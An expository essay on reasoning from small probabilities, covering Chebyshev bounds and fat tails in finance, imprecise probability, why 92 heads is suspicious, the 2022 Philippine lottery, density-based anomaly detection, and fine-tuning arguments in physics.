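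Poincaré held that a calculation of probability has no meaning until someone adopts a convention about the distribution, which is a version of the content thesis. But he also held that the probability calculus is useful chiefly where every continuous convention gives the same answer. In these cases, someone must assume that there is a continuous distribution but needn't say which.

### Bounds from a few facts

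The standard deviation measures how widely a quantity spreads around its mean, and its square, the variance, is the average squared distance from the mean. Using only the mean and standard deviation, Chebyshev's inequality shows that the probability of a result at least k standard deviations from the mean is at most 1/k². At ten standard deviations, the limit is 1/100. If the probability were higher, those results alone would make the average squared distance more than (1/100) × 10² = 1 times the variance, which is impossible because the variance is that average.

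Without further information, we can't lower the limit below 1/100. A quantity that equals its mean 99% of the time, and otherwise lands ten standard deviations above or below it, reaches that limit. If we also know that the distribution has a single peak, the limit falls to 1/225. If we know that it is normal (a bell curve), the probability is about 1.5 × 10<sup>−23</sup>. Most of the astonishment at a "ten-sigma event" (one that is ten standard deviations from the mean) therefore comes from the assumed shape of the distribution.

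Bankers have often relied on the normal distribution. In August 2007 David Viniar, the chief financial officer of Goldman Sachs, explained heavy losses at one of its hedge funds by saying that the firm was seeing 25-standard-deviation moves several days in a row. Dowd, Cotter and colleagues (2008), in *How Unlucky is 25-Sigma?*, calculated that under a normal distribution a daily loss of that size should occur about once in 10<sup>135</sup> years. Chebyshev's limit, which doesn't assume a normal distribution, caps the daily probability at 1/625. At 250 trading days a year, that would allow one such loss every two and a half years on average.

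Dowd and his co-authors anticipated the objection that real losses have fatter tails than the bell curve, meaning more probability far from the centre. They replied that it makes no practical difference whether the true probability is 10<sup>−136</sup> or 10<sup>−36</sup>. They are right about those two numbers, but fat tails can raise the probability far above either.

*Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) compares probabilities for a "10 sigma" loss that partners in a failed hedge fund offered as their excuse. A loss that large has a probability of about 1 in 10<sup>23</sup> under the normal distribution, but 1 in 203 under one fat-tailed alternative of the same scale. If these are the only two candidates, the loss is strong evidence against the normal distribution, which the partners' excuse assumed. Even someone who initially gave the fat-tailed distribution a probability of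 one in ten billion would, by Bayes's rule, give the normal distribution a probability of about 1.5 × 10<sup>−11</sup> after a single such loss.

*Evaluating probabilities without model risk* (2025) fits a normal distribution to 2,013 daily returns of the Dow Jones index from 2015 to 2022, and finds that a fall of more than 10% has a probability of 1.46 × 10<sup>−17</sup>, or about once in 270 trillion years of trading. This estimate is absurd, since the largest fall in the same data was 13.84%, measured as a change in the logarithm of the price. A 10% fall is about 8.5 standard deviations from the mean, so Chebyshev's inequality puts its probability at no more than 1.4%, or three or four days a year, which is far too pessimistic.

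Chebyshev's inequality still assumes that the variance is finite and that we know it. The fat-tailed alternative in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* has infinite variance, so the inequality doesn't apply to it. Even a finite variance is hard to estimate when a few rare days account for much of it, because an estimate made before those days occur will be too low.

Partial information can also limit the probability that two events both happen. Suppose each of two safeguards fails with probability 1/1,000, and we don't know how the failures are related. The probability that both fail could be anywhere from zero, if they never fail together, to 1/1,000, if they always do. The usual figure of one in a million assumes that they fail independently. The probability that at least one fails is between 1/1,000 and 2/1,000, so the missing information hardly matters there.

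### Trials without a formula

Suppose a station manager wants to know how often a new ticket gate jams, and 3,000 passengers go through it without a jam. If the gate jammed with probability p each time, independently, the chance of seeing no jams would be (1 − p)<sup>3,000</sup>. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 1/1,000, so statisticians call 1/1,000 a 95% upper limit on p. In general, no failures in n trials gives a limit of about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three.

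The 95% means that if the gate jammed more than once in 1,000 uses, a run of 3,000 trials without a jam would happen less than 5% of the time. It doesn't mean that there is a 95% probability that the gate jams less often than that, which would also depend on how common gates with different jam rates are. Suppose 99% of gates from this factory jam once in 500 uses and the other 1% never jam. Only about 1 in 400 of the bad gates would get through 3,000 trials without jamming, but bad gates are so common that a gate with a clean record still has about a 20% chance of being bad.

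The limit also assumes that the trials are independent. If the morning's humidity determines whether the gate works or jams all day, then 100 passengers a day for 30 days amount to only 30 trials, and the limit rises to about 1/10. The trials are also informative only about the process that produced them, in this case July's passengers, tickets and weather.

The same limit can be used to check the Dow Jones study. *Evaluating probabilities without model risk* also gives an upper bound on the probability of losses larger than any in its data. For a fall of more than 20 on its scale, the bound is about 1 in 2,900. But 2,013 days without such a fall can't rule out a probability of 1 in 1,000 at 95% confidence, even if the days are independent. The 1 in 2,900 bound must therefore rely on something besides the number of days without a crash.

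### Borrowing from another distribution

The manager may want to know about January. If she can compare January's conditions with July's, she doesn't have to start again. Let p be the density of conditions in July and q the density in January, and suppose that q is never more than K times p. For any set A of conditions,

Q(A) = ∫<sub>A</sub> q ≤ K ∫<sub>A</sub> p = K P(A)

where P(A) and Q(A) are the probabilities of A in July and in January. If the gate jams under the same conditions in both months, and those conditions have a probability of 10<sup>−6</sup> in July, then with K = 1,000 they have a probability of at most 10<sup>−3</sup> in January. She doesn't need to know which conditions cause a jam. The choice of units and coordinates doesn't matter either, because it cancels out of the ratio.

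K is often the weak point. Frost has a density of zero in July, so if January brings frost, no K is large enough. Small differences can also multiply. If 100 independent conditions each have a density ratio of up to 1.1, the overall ratio can reach about 14,000. Even if K is only 1,000, there are too few July trials, because their upper limit of 1/1,000 becomes a limit of 1 for January, which rules nothing out. To get a limit of 10<sup>−3</sup> for January, the manager would need about three million clean trials in July.

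The cube factory shows that the comparison can work in one direction and fail in the other. When the volume is uniform, the side s has density 3s², which is at most 3 times its density when the side is uniform. An event with a probability of one in a million under the uniform side therefore has a probability of at most three in a million under the uniform volume. The reverse ratio, 1/(3s²), grows without limit as s approaches zero. A side of at most a hundredth of a foot has a probability of one in a million if the volume is uniform, but one in a hundred, or 10,000 times as much, if the side is uniform.

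### Sets of distributions

All these arguments work with many distributions at once. The theory of imprecise probability makes that the normal way to represent uncertainty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) describes the set of distributions as a committee whose members each have a complete set of definite opinions. An event's lower value is the lowest probability any member gives it, and its upper value is the highest. If no member attains the extreme, the limit is used instead. For the two worn dice, a double one had a lower value of 0.01 and an upper value of 0.0625, which is low enough to call it improbable.

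Applied work also uses sets of distributions. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) describes how to judge whether further research is worth doing when the evidence doesn't single out one distribution. The analyst collects the distributions consistent with the evidence and calculates the value of the research across the set. These distributions may come from competing ways of extrapolating the data or from quantities known only as ranges.

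An urn that Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961 shows why someone might want more than one distribution. It contains 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportion. The probability of drawing red is 1/3, and the probability of drawing blue is anywhere from 0 to 2/3. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but also on "not red" rather than on "not blue". No single distribution can explain both choices, because the first requires red to be more probable than blue and the second requires the opposite. The choices make sense for someone who prefers bets with known probabilities.

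A set of distributions also avoids the trouble with the cube factory, because we don't have to decide which quantity to treat as uniform. If we know only that one of the side, the area or the volume is uniformly distributed, the probability that the side is at most half a foot has a lower value of 1/8 and an upper value of 1/2. If we admit every distribution, the values become 0 and 1, which accurately reflect our ignorance but give us no basis for calling small cubes improbable.

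Inconclusive evidence also cannot reduce total ignorance of this kind. If the probability of a hypothesis could start anywhere from 0 to 1, it could still be anywhere from 0 to 1 after the evidence, because the range includes starting values so close to 0 or 1 that the evidence barely changes them. Slightly narrower limits allow the evidence to narrow the range. If the probability starts between 0.01 and 0.99, evidence that is 1,000 times likelier when the hypothesis is true raises the lower limit to about 0.91.

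Evidence can even widen the range. In a puzzle by the philosopher Roger White, someone writes a claim you know nothing about on one side of a fair coin and its denial on the other, putting whichever is true on the heads side. He paints over the coin so that you can't tell which side is heads, then tosses it, and it lands with the claim facing up. Before the toss, your probability for heads was 1/2. Now you know that the coin landed heads if the claim is true and tails if it is false, so your probability for heads could be anything from 0 to 1. This is strange, but each member of the committee is reasoning correctly. A member who was confident of the claim should now be confident of heads.

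The best-known objection is about betting. In *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, Elga (2010) argues that a perfectly rational person would have an exact probability even when having one seems silly. Elga imagines a stranger who pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and then a smaller tube of toothpaste from a bag. A range such as 10% to 80% looks more sensible here than an exact probability that the next object will be toothpaste.

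His argument uses two bets on some claim H, offered one right after the other. Bet A loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 otherwise, while Bet B wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 otherwise. Taking both guarantees a gain of $5, so it can't be rational to refuse both. If p is the probability of H, the expected gain in dollars is 15 − 25p from Bet A and 25p − 10 from Bet B. Someone with an exact probability turns down A only if p is at least 60%, and B only if p is at most 40%, so she never turns down both. For someone whose range is 10% to 80%, the expected gain runs from −$5 to $12.50 on A and from −$7.50 to $10 on B. Each bet therefore seems optional, and if both are, she may refuse both and pass up a certain $5.

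She could avoid this by betting as if the probability of H were 45%, the middle of her range. A ticket that pays $100 if H is true would then be worth exactly $45 to her, and Elga points out that this restores the false precision the range was meant to avoid.

Other rules do better. Elga (2012), in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, conceded that his argument fails against one of them, which is to choose whatever has the best worst-case expected gain across the set. Someone with the widest possible range who follows this rule and looks ahead will see that if she takes A, she will also take B, since that turns a possible loss into a certain $5 gain. If she refuses A, she will also refuse B and gain nothing, so she takes A. However, following this rule sometimes means paying to avoid relevant information.

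*Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* (Bradley and Steele, 2014) argues that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that people with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of choices. *A forward looking decision rule for imprecise credences* (Sud, 2013) gives another rule that handles the two bets, but then constructs a more elaborate puzzle that is harder to avoid. Which rule to follow is still disputed.

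Even if Elga is right that a rational person must bet as though she had one exact probability, she need not be able to defend that number to anyone else. He allows that the same evidence might permit several exact probabilities. Two people looking at the stranger's bag could then bet on toothpaste at 20% and 70% without either making a mistake, and neither could tell the other that the evidence makes toothpaste improbable.

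## Why a small probability alone does not make an outcome remarkable

Even a complete distribution doesn't determine which improbable outcomes should make us doubt it. Tom Stoppard's play *Rosencrantz and Guildenstern Are Dead* opens with two men betting on coin tosses, and the coin comes up heads 92 times in a row. If the coin is fair and the tosses are independent, that run has probability (1/2)<sup>92</sup>, or about 2 × 10<sup>−28</sup>. But every other sequence of 92 tosses has exactly the same probability, including a jumbled one starting HTTHTHTTTH. If such a low probability were enough to discredit the assumption that the coin is fair, every series of 92 tosses would discredit it.

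### Is a run of 92 heads surprising?

Guildenstern, one of the two men, considers several unsettling explanations and then seems to decide he doesn't need one, because each coin was as likely to land heads as tails. The philosopher Martin Smith agrees with him in *Why Throwing 92 Heads in a Row Is Not Surprising* (2017). Smith relies on what he calls the conjunction principle: if two events are independent and neither would be surprising, it wouldn't be surprising for both to happen. One head isn't surprising, so two heads aren't. The third toss is independent of the first two, so three heads aren't surprising either, and the same reasoning extends to 92. Smith also holds that it is rational to be surprised by an event if and only if it requires investigation and explanation, and there is nothing to investigate if we know that the coin is fair.

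Baras and Na'aman reject both premises in *What Makes Something Surprising?*. Someone can expect heads and tails equally on every toss but still expect 92 heads less than at least one tail. Two events can also matter together when neither matters alone. It doesn't matter that Elizabeth Bennet went to a particular ball, or that Mr Darcy did, but it matters a great deal that they both went to the same one.

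Baras and Na'aman hold that surprise is fitting when a fact is both unexpected and significant to the person. The exact number of leaves on a tree is unexpected, but hardly anybody has reason to care about it. Someone who wins a million dollars in a million-ticket lottery should be surprised, even though nothing needs investigating. They don't think low probability is necessary for surprise to be fitting. The sum 0.01 + 0.001 + 0.0002 + 0.00003 + 0.000005 + ..., built from the Fibonacci numbers 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, ..., is exactly 1/89. Most people find that surprising, although standard probability theory gives mathematical truths a probability of 1.

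They make a good case that surprise doesn't always call for an explanation. But they agree with Smith that if we know the coin is fair, 92 heads can only be a coincidence. In *A Puzzle About Information, Probability and Surprise*, Ohene (2021) argues that after such a run we no longer know the coin is fair. Given a reasonable prior probability that the coin is unfair, 92 heads makes us practically certain that it is. This is the best reply to Smith, because no gambler would stay confident in a coin after a run like that. Ohene still has to explain why 92 heads should make us doubt the coin when the jumbled sequence doesn't.

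An obvious explanation is that we group sequences by their number of heads. The philosopher Marc Lange, answering a reader's question about 20 heads in a row, points out that many more sequences have ten heads and ten tails (Lange (2008)). There are 184,756 of them, and only one with 20 heads. But the distribution doesn't determine this grouping. Smith, in *Justification, Normalcy and Randomness*, imagines 100 coins with a yellow dot on the heads side of some and the tails side of others. The jumbled sequence might then be the one in which every coin shows its dot, while 100 heads would be a jumble of dots and blanks.

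More than 90% of the sequences have between 42 and 58 heads, so it seems reasonable to believe that the result will be one of them. By the same reasoning, we can believe that the number of yellow dots will also be in that range. With enough colours, these beliefs can contradict each other. Smith shows this with four coins and three colours of dot, arranged so that every result with two heads shows either none or all four of some colour.

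Smith criticizes Goodman and Salow's theory, in which what we are justified in believing depends on how we divide up the outcomes, which in turn depends on the question under discussion. He finds it hard to accept that learning about some irrelevant dots should change what we can truthfully claim to be justified in believing about the coins.

### Naming the event beforehand

An older approach lets people group the outcomes however they like, provided they do so before looking. According to Cournot's principle, an event of very small probability that we single out in advance will not happen. In the version in Kolmogorov's 1933 book, we can be practically certain that such an event won't happen in a single trial. The principle connects the mathematics to observation because we can use it to judge when a result counts against a distribution. Without the words "in advance", it would fail whenever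 anyone tossed 92 coins. If a woman writes down the jumbled sequence before the toss and the coins then land in that order, she has as much reason for suspicion as if they had all landed heads.

Significance tests extend the idea to less extreme results. The tester chooses a test statistic, a number that summarizes the data and defines which results count as extreme. The p-value is the probability, if the hypothesis under test is true, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. Suppose the statistic is how far the number of heads is from 46. Then 92 heads has a p-value of about 4 × 10<sup>−28</sup>, since 92 tails would be equally extreme, and a jumble with exactly 46 heads has a p-value of 1. Particle physicists conventionally require a p-value of about 10<sup>−7</sup> before they claim a discovery, according to Fowlie (2024), in *A cry of distress from Nature?*

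The p-value depends heavily on the choice of statistic. The sequence HTHTHT, continued for 92 tosses, has 46 heads, so its p-value is also 1 if the tester counts heads. But if the tester counts switches between heads and tails, and treats a large number of them as extreme, the p-value is 4 × 10<sup>−28</sup>. A tester who chooses the statistic afterwards can get a very small p-value for any sequence of this length, for example by counting how many tosses match the sequence that just came up.

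People make the same mistake outside statistics. *What a coincidence!* (Grimmett, 1998) describes a dispute over predictions supposedly hidden in the Hebrew text of the Old Testament, including one of the 1995 murder of Israeli prime minister Yitzhak Rabin. The sceptics agree that people can find such messages, but say that anyone who searches a large book this way will find similar coincidences.

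In October 2022, New York's Take Five lottery drew the same five numbers at midday and in the evening, and the New York Post put the odds at 1 in 331 billion. *No Lottery Miracle* (2022) points out that the newspaper's experts got this figure by squaring the 1 in 575,757 chance of winning with one ticket. That is the probability that both draws match a set of numbers named beforehand. Nobody had named one, so the evening draw only had to match the midday draw, which has a probability of 1 in 575,757. With one such pair of draws a day, we should expect a match about once in 1,600 years, and a match in many other lotteries could have made similar news.

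We can also allow for patterns that nobody thought to name. Suppose people would have found a billion of the possible sequences of 92 tosses striking, including all tails and strict alternation. The probability that a fair coin produces any of them is still only about 2 × 10<sup>−19</sup>, so it hardly matters which sequences are on the list. It matters much more with ten tosses, because there are only 1,024 possible sequences. If people would find 50 of them striking, a fair coin will produce one of those about 5% of the time.

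### A likelier alternative

Paul Horwich holds that for an event to be surprising, it must be improbable, and some alternative assumption that isn't itself extremely improbable must make it more probable. David Harker objects in *A Surprise for Horwich (and Some Advocates of the Fine-Tuning Argument)* (2012) that this misses important features of surprise. In *Seeing Patterns in Randomness*, Maguire, Moser and colleagues take a view closer to Horwich's, that surprising observations undermine our existing model and suggest a different cause. Whichever account of surprise is right, the alternative matters in judging whether a result is evidence against a fair coin.

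Bayes's rule shows how much it matters. The odds on one hypothesis against another after the evidence are the prior odds, multiplied by how many times likelier the evidence is under the first hypothesis. Suppose we give a two-headed coin a prior probability of one in a million, and otherwise assume that the coin is fair. A two-headed coin is certain to produce 92 heads, so the odds in its favour become

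10<sup>−6</sup> × 1/2<sup>−92</sup> ≈ 5 × 10<sup>21</sup>

to one. Far fewer heads would have been enough to make us suspicious. After 20 the odds are about even, because 2<sup>20</sup> is just over a million, and after 30 they are about 1,000 to 1. The jumbled sequence has tails in it, so it rules out the two-headed coin entirely.

Someone could object that the jumbled sequence has a rival explanation too, namely that the coin was fixed to give exactly this sequence. Under that hypothesis the sequence is certain, just as 92 heads is certain with a two-headed coin. But there is a hypothesis like this for every possible sequence. If we give all of them together a prior probability of one in a million and divide it equally, each gets 10<sup>−6</sup> × 2<sup>−92</sup>. The odds on the one that fits are then

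(10<sup>−6</sup> × 2<sup>−92</sup>) × 1/2<sup>−92</sup> = 10<sup>−6</sup>

so the evidence hasn't raised the probability that someone fixed the coin at all. The hypothesis gained a factor of 2<sup>92</sup> from predicting the sequence, but it had already lost the same factor because it was only one of 2<sup>92</sup> such hypotheses.

Dividing the prior equally applies the principle of indifference, but much of the argument doesn't depend on doing so. A fixed sequence needs a prior of about 2<sup>−92</sup> to reach even odds, and if the total prior for all fixed sequences is only one in a million, at most about one in a million of the sequences can have that much. So however we divide the prior, a fair coin will make a fix look more likely than not in at most about one in a million series. All heads can reasonably get a much larger share than the jumbled sequence, because a two-headed coin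 is easy to make and lands heads on every toss.

This also helps explain the yellow dots. If somebody paints the dots before the tosses and every coin lands dot up, we naturally suspect that the painter also tampered with the coins. If they paint the dots afterwards, they can make any sequence come out all dots, so the match is no evidence of tampering. Naming an event in advance matters for a similar reason, since it makes it more plausible that someone who made or knew of the prediction also controlled the result.

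Some philosophers instead treat strikingness itself as a reason to doubt chance, and a few of them conclude that life-permitting constants of physics call for an explanation. Baras argues against that principle in *A strike against a striking principle*. The calculation for the two-headed coin doesn't need the principle, but it does need a prior probability that the coin has two heads. People can disagree about that prior, but anyone who still thinks the coin is probably fair after 92 heads would have to have started with one below about 2 × 10<sup>−28</sup>.

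### The Philippine lottery

On 1 October 2022, the Philippines' Grand Lotto drew the numbers 9, 18, 27, 36, 45 and 54, all multiples of nine. According to Inquirer's *What are the chances?* (2022), 433 bettors shared the jackpot of ₱236,091,188. In a fair draw of six numbers from 55, this combination had a probability of 1 in 28,989,675, the same as every other.

The number of winners depends on another distribution, that of the numbers people choose for their tickets. Senate Minority Leader Aquilino Pimentel confused the two when he called it suspicious that 433 people won despite a chance of winning of one in many millions (Senate of the Philippines, *'Katakataka': Pimentel says of PCSO Grand Lotto jackpot result*, 2022). PhilSTAR Life's *Statistical improbability or a miracle?* reports that the mathematician Guido David put the probability of 433 winners at one in a number with 1,224 zeros.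 We get a figure of about that size if we assume that each of seven million tickets is equally likely to have any combination, independently of the others. But David also said that the pattern in the winning numbers might have attracted more bets.

The Manila Times reports 433 winning tickets, two of which belonged to the same bettor, so there were 432 winners. Each ticket won ₱545,245, the jackpot divided by 433.

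The smaller prizes let us check whether buyers chose their numbers evenly. Manila Bulletin's *433 bettors hit Grand Lotto jackpot prize* (2022) lists 331 second prizes, for five correct numbers, and 2,491 third prizes, for four. In any draw, 294 combinations have exactly five correct numbers and 17,640 have exactly four. If buyers had chosen evenly, 2,491 third prizes would imply about 4.1 million tickets, and we would expect about 42 second prizes and 0.14 jackpots. There were actually 331 second prizes and 433 jackpots, so the tickets must have been bunched on and around the winning combination.

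If about 4.1 million tickets were sold, one in 9,500 with the multiples of nine would account for all 433 winners. This is plausible. FlowingData's *Impossible or improbable lottery results* (2022) quotes the mathematician Terence Tao's observation that many buyers don't choose their numbers completely at random, and PhilSTAR Life notes that the multiples of nine lie along a diagonal on the entry form. The University of Technology Sydney's *Can 433 people win a lottery jackpot?* gives two similar cases. Britain had an unusually large number of winners in 2018, when five of the six numbers were multiples of seven, and several people won the jackpot in South Africa in 2020 with 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10.

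The popularity of the pattern explains the number of winners, but it doesn't show that the draw was fair. Scientific American's *How math can reveal lottery fraud* explains that we also need to know how likely these numbers would be in a rigged lottery. A cheat who wanted the whole jackpot would avoid a popular combination, since sharing with 432 other tickets would leave very little. If most cheats think this way, the draw is evidence *against* rigging. But a careless cheat who chose numbers as the public does would pick the multiples of nine about once in 9,500 times, making this draw about 3,000 times more likely than it would be in a fair lottery. Someone who put the chance of such a cheat at one in a thousand before the draw should now think it about three times as likely as a fair draw.

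A prior of one in a thousand seems too high for that kind of cheating, but fraud in general isn't far-fetched. NZ Herald's *'Everything can be explained'* reports that lottery officials were convicted of bribery and other offences over the previous decade, including in a case where they pocketed prize money. A leak of the winning numbers to hundreds of people is harder to believe. The jackpot tickets came from all over the country, with 152 from Metro Manila and 34 from the next largest source, Cavite, according to Manila Bulletin's *152 of 433 Grand Lotto winners came from Metro Manila, says PCSO* (2022). It's also not obvious why a leak would produce so many tickets with only five correct numbers. Pimentel was still asking the lottery office for an explanation at a hearing in January 2024.

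### The likeliest outcome may not be typical

All 92-toss sequences of a fair coin are equally likely. When some outcomes are more likely than others, treating the least likely ones as suspicious can be a serious mistake.

Suppose a coin lands heads 90% of the time and we toss it 100 times. The most likely sequence is all heads, with a probability of 0.9<sup>100</sup>, or about 2.7 × 10<sup>−5</sup>. Any particular sequence with 90 heads and 10 tails has a probability of about 7.6 × 10<sup>−15</sup>, which is about 3.5 billion times smaller. But there are about 17 trillion such sequences, so the probability of getting exactly 90 heads is about 13%, and the probability of getting between 85 and 95 is about 94%. A sensible observer who saw 100 heads would wonder whether someone had swapped the coin, but a rule that flags the least probable sequences first would flag 100 heads last, because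 it is the most probable sequence.

Information theorists call a sequence of n tosses typical if its probability is close to 2<sup>−nH</sup>, where H is the entropy of one toss, the average value of −log<sub>2</sub> of the result's probability. For a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, H is about 0.469. A typical sequence of 100 tosses therefore has a probability close to 2<sup>−46.9</sup>, or about 7.6 × 10<sup>−15</sup>, which is the probability of any particular sequence with 90 heads. A sequence of 100 heads is not typical because its probability is much higher than this.

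A low probability density alone does not make an outcome remarkable either. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers. If a point has that many independent coordinates, each following a standard bell curve, its density is highest where they are all zero. Yet nearly every such point is about 55 units from that centre, because the region near the centre has so little volume.

Christopher Bishop proposed in 1994 that a neural network's users could detect unfamiliar inputs by their low density. Eric Nalisnick and colleagues tested this idea on modern image models in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2019). They trained models to estimate the density of small photographs of animals and vehicles, then gave them photographs of house numbers. The models assigned higher densities to the house numbers than to pictures like those they were trained on, so a rule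 that flagged low densities would have missed the unfamiliar pictures. Part of the reason is that the house-number pictures vary less around a similar average, which puts them nearer the centre.

Nalisnick and colleagues later proposed testing for typicality instead, by flagging a batch of inputs if its average log-density is too high or too low. This test would catch the 100 heads, but it can't separate two kinds of picture that happen to have similar densities, and its results still depend on the coordinates. In the coordinates Le Lan and Dinh use to make the density flat, the test would treat every input as typical. Le Lan and Dinh conclude that detecting anomalies by density relies on strong assumptions that people usually leave unstated, and that better density estimates wouldn't remove the need for them. Comparing the density with that of a rival distribution avoids the coordinate problem,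 as it did in the particle searches, but someone has to choose the rival.

These problems persist in newer image generators. Diffusion models generate images by gradually removing noise. Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2025) searched for pictures to which these models assign unusually high densities, and found many that were cartoon-like or blurry, even when the training data contained nothing of the kind. Guth, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli (2025) found that the log-density of ordinary photographs varies widely with their content. Ordinary photographs may therefore not share a narrow range of densities, which makes typicality harder to use too.

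## The dispute over fine-tuning in physics

Physicists and astronomers have long argued from small probabilities to the need for an explanation. In 1734, the Swiss mathematician Daniel Bernoulli shared a prize from the Paris Academy of Sciences for *Physical and Astronomical Researches*, an essay on why the planets' orbits lie in nearly the same plane. He began by trying to show that this was no accident. He compared the orbits of the six planets then known and found that the largest angle between any two, Mercury's and the Earth's, was 6°54′. Orbits placed at random could cross at any angle up to 90°, and 6°54′ is about a thirteenth of that. Once one orbit is fixed, each of the other five has to fall within the limit, so the odds against all five doing so by chance are 13<sup>5</sup> − 1, or 371,292, to 1.

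He gave two other calculations. In the one he preferred, the five orbits had to stay inside a belt covering a seventeenth of a sphere, and the odds were 1,419,856 to 1. In the other, he measured all six orbits against the Sun's equator and got 2,985,983 to 1. He admitted that his method wasn't exact, but said that a much larger or smaller number wouldn't change his view.

He was right about that. The figure of a thirteenth comes from treating every angle from 0° to 90° as equally likely. If we instead assume that a line at right angles to each orbit is equally likely to point in any direction, small angles become rarer, because a sphere has less area close to a given point than far from it. The probability of an angle below 6°54′ is then 1 − cos 6.9°, or about 1/138, and the odds against five such orbits rise to about 50 billion to 1. As in the cube factory, the probability depends on which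 quantity we treat as uniform, but here both choices lead to the same conclusion.

All these calculations assume that the orbits took their positions independently, which Bernoulli concluded was false. He proposed that an atmosphere around the Sun had pushed the planets towards the plane of its equator. Astronomers now think instead that the planets formed from a disc of gas and dust rotating around the young Sun. The material in such a disc moves in nearly one plane, so the planets that form from it should too. The disc theory therefore replaces the assumption of independent orbits with one of strongly correlated orbits, which makes their near-alignment likely.

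Bernoulli could reject chance without knowing the right distribution or cause, because he only had to state the distribution he was rejecting. He also had other cases to compare. Most of the known moons of Jupiter and Saturn kept close to a common plane as well, while 24 comets had an average inclination of 43°39′, close to the 45° he expected if nothing had aligned them. Physicists who argue from the constants of nature have only one set of constants.

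### Two near-cancellations

The Standard Model is the accepted theory of the known particles and of every force except gravity. One of its particles, the Higgs boson, is much lighter than many physicists think it should be. Wells (2018), in *Finetuned Cancellations and Improbable Theories*, writes its mass m<sub>H</sub> as

m<sub>H</sub>² = m<sub>0</sub>² + cΛ²

where m<sub>0</sub>² is a free constant and cΛ² is a correction from quantum effects. Λ is the highest energy at which the theory still works, and c is a number not much smaller than 1. If the theory works up to the Planck scale, where gravity can no longer be ignored, Λ is about 10<sup>18</sup> GeV (a proton's mass is about 1 GeV). The correction is then around 10<sup>36</sup>, but the sum has to be around 10<sup>4</sup>. The two terms must therefore have opposite signs and agree to about 32 digits.

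The cosmological constant raises a similar problem. It acts like an energy present throughout empty space, and it is the simplest explanation of why the universe's expansion is speeding up. It too is the sum of a quantum contribution and a free constant, which here comes from general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. Physicists often say that the quantum contribution is about 120 orders of magnitude larger than the observed value, so the free constant has to cancel nearly all of it.

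Neither cancellation causes trouble in practice, because only the sums are observable and physicists can set each free constant to whatever value gives the measured result. Many still consider such precise adjustments too improbable to accept. They call a theory natural if it doesn't need such adjustments, and many expected the Large Hadron Collider to find new particles that would make the Higgs mass natural. The most popular candidates came from supersymmetry, a theory in which the known particles have partners whose contributions cancel theirs, but the collider hasn't found any of these partners.

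### Hossenfelder's argument

The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder thinks these may not be problems. In *Screams for Explanation* (2018), she starts from the premise that a very large or very small number needs explaining only if it is unlikely in a way we can quantify.

This is her most doubtful premise. In Newton's physics, it was a coincidence that the mass that resists a push equals the mass that gravity acts on. Nobody had a distribution over the possible ratios of the two, but Einstein thought the equality needed a reason, and he built general relativity around one. She could reply that experimenters had checked the equality on many materials, whereas there is only one Higgs mass. She also accepts looking for explanations, and objects only to treating smallness alone as a sign that there is one to find.

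Hossenfelder's second premise is that "unlikely" requires a probability distribution over the values a constant might have had, and her third is that nobody knows this distribution. Physicists usually assume, often without saying so, that pure numbers are spread fairly evenly between about −1 and 1. They conclude that a typical number should be around 1 in size, which she calls circular. If they had assumed a spread of 10<sup>−14</sup> instead, differences of 10<sup>−14</sup> would have been typical. A physicist who objects that a spread of 10<sup>−14</sup> is itself suspiciously small is making a claim about which distributions are probable, and that claim would need a distribution over distributions.

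Finally, she argues that observation can't supply the missing distribution, because we have only one set of laws of nature. If there were many universes with different constants, our constants would at least belong to a real population. *Evidence for the Multiverse in the Standard Model and Beyond* (2007) defines a "naturalness probability" from an explicit distribution over such universes. But physicists who do this have to decide how to weight the universes, which they call the measure problem. Bayesian methods don't help either, in her view, because they move the choice of distribution into the prior.

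She concludes that naturalness is ill-defined without a stated distribution. Simply postulating one brings back the kind of arbitrary choice that naturalness was supposed to remove.

She also asks why only the numbers in a theory should have to be probable. Quantum mechanics describes the state of a system as a vector in an abstract space only because this works, and nobody asks how probable it was that vectors would describe nature. A defender of naturalness can reply that a number has an obvious list of alternatives and an axiom doesn't. That difference makes the question easier to ask about numbers, but it doesn't provide the probabilities.

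Hossenfelder accepts arguments of this kind where the distribution is known. Astronomers can say how unusual our solar system is because they have collected statistics on others. She contrasts this with an old objection to the idea that the Earth goes round the Sun. If the Earth moves, nearby stars should appear to shift during the year, but nobody could see a shift. For the shift to be too small to see, the stars had to be enormously far away. Critics thought this unnatural because they expected the distances between stars to resemble those between planets. They had assumed the wrong distribution, since such distances are ordinary for stars.

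The cases of the stars and the planetary orbits are more alike than she suggests. In both, a tiny probability correctly showed that one of the assumptions behind it was false, but not which one. Bernoulli rightly rejected the assumption that the orbits were independent. The critics rejected the Earth's motion, when they should have rejected their assumption about distances.

A physicist could also propose a distribution for a constant and run a significance test on it. This is standard practice, and *Lost in Math?* (2019), a review of Hossenfelder's book of nearly the same name, brings it into the debate. Hossenfelder allows that fine-tuning arguments could serve as hypotheses in this way but doubts that they work very well. She knows of only one successful prediction from naturalness, that of the charm quark, and counts three failures: the Higgs mass, the cosmological constant, and the unexplained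 absence of a certain asymmetry in the strong nuclear force.

### Two numbers between 0 and 1

Wells reduces the Higgs problem to a toy case, in which x and y are independent numbers, each uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Each pair can be drawn as a point in a square with sides of length 1. The points where x and y differ by less than 0.001 form a thin strip along the diagonal. The rest of the square consists of two triangles, which together make a square with sides of 0.999. The probability of such a small difference is therefore 1 − 0.999², or about 0.002.

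Now suppose that x and y are two readings of the same random length, each nearly always accurate to within 0.0004. Each reading is still spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, but the probability that they differ by less than 0.001 is close to 1, because both depend on the same length. If some mechanism always kept them half a unit apart, the probability would be 0. Finding the probability of a near-cancellation therefore requires knowing how the numbers are related as well as how each is distributed. Similarly, Bernoulli treated the orbits as independent, whereas the disc gives them a common cause.

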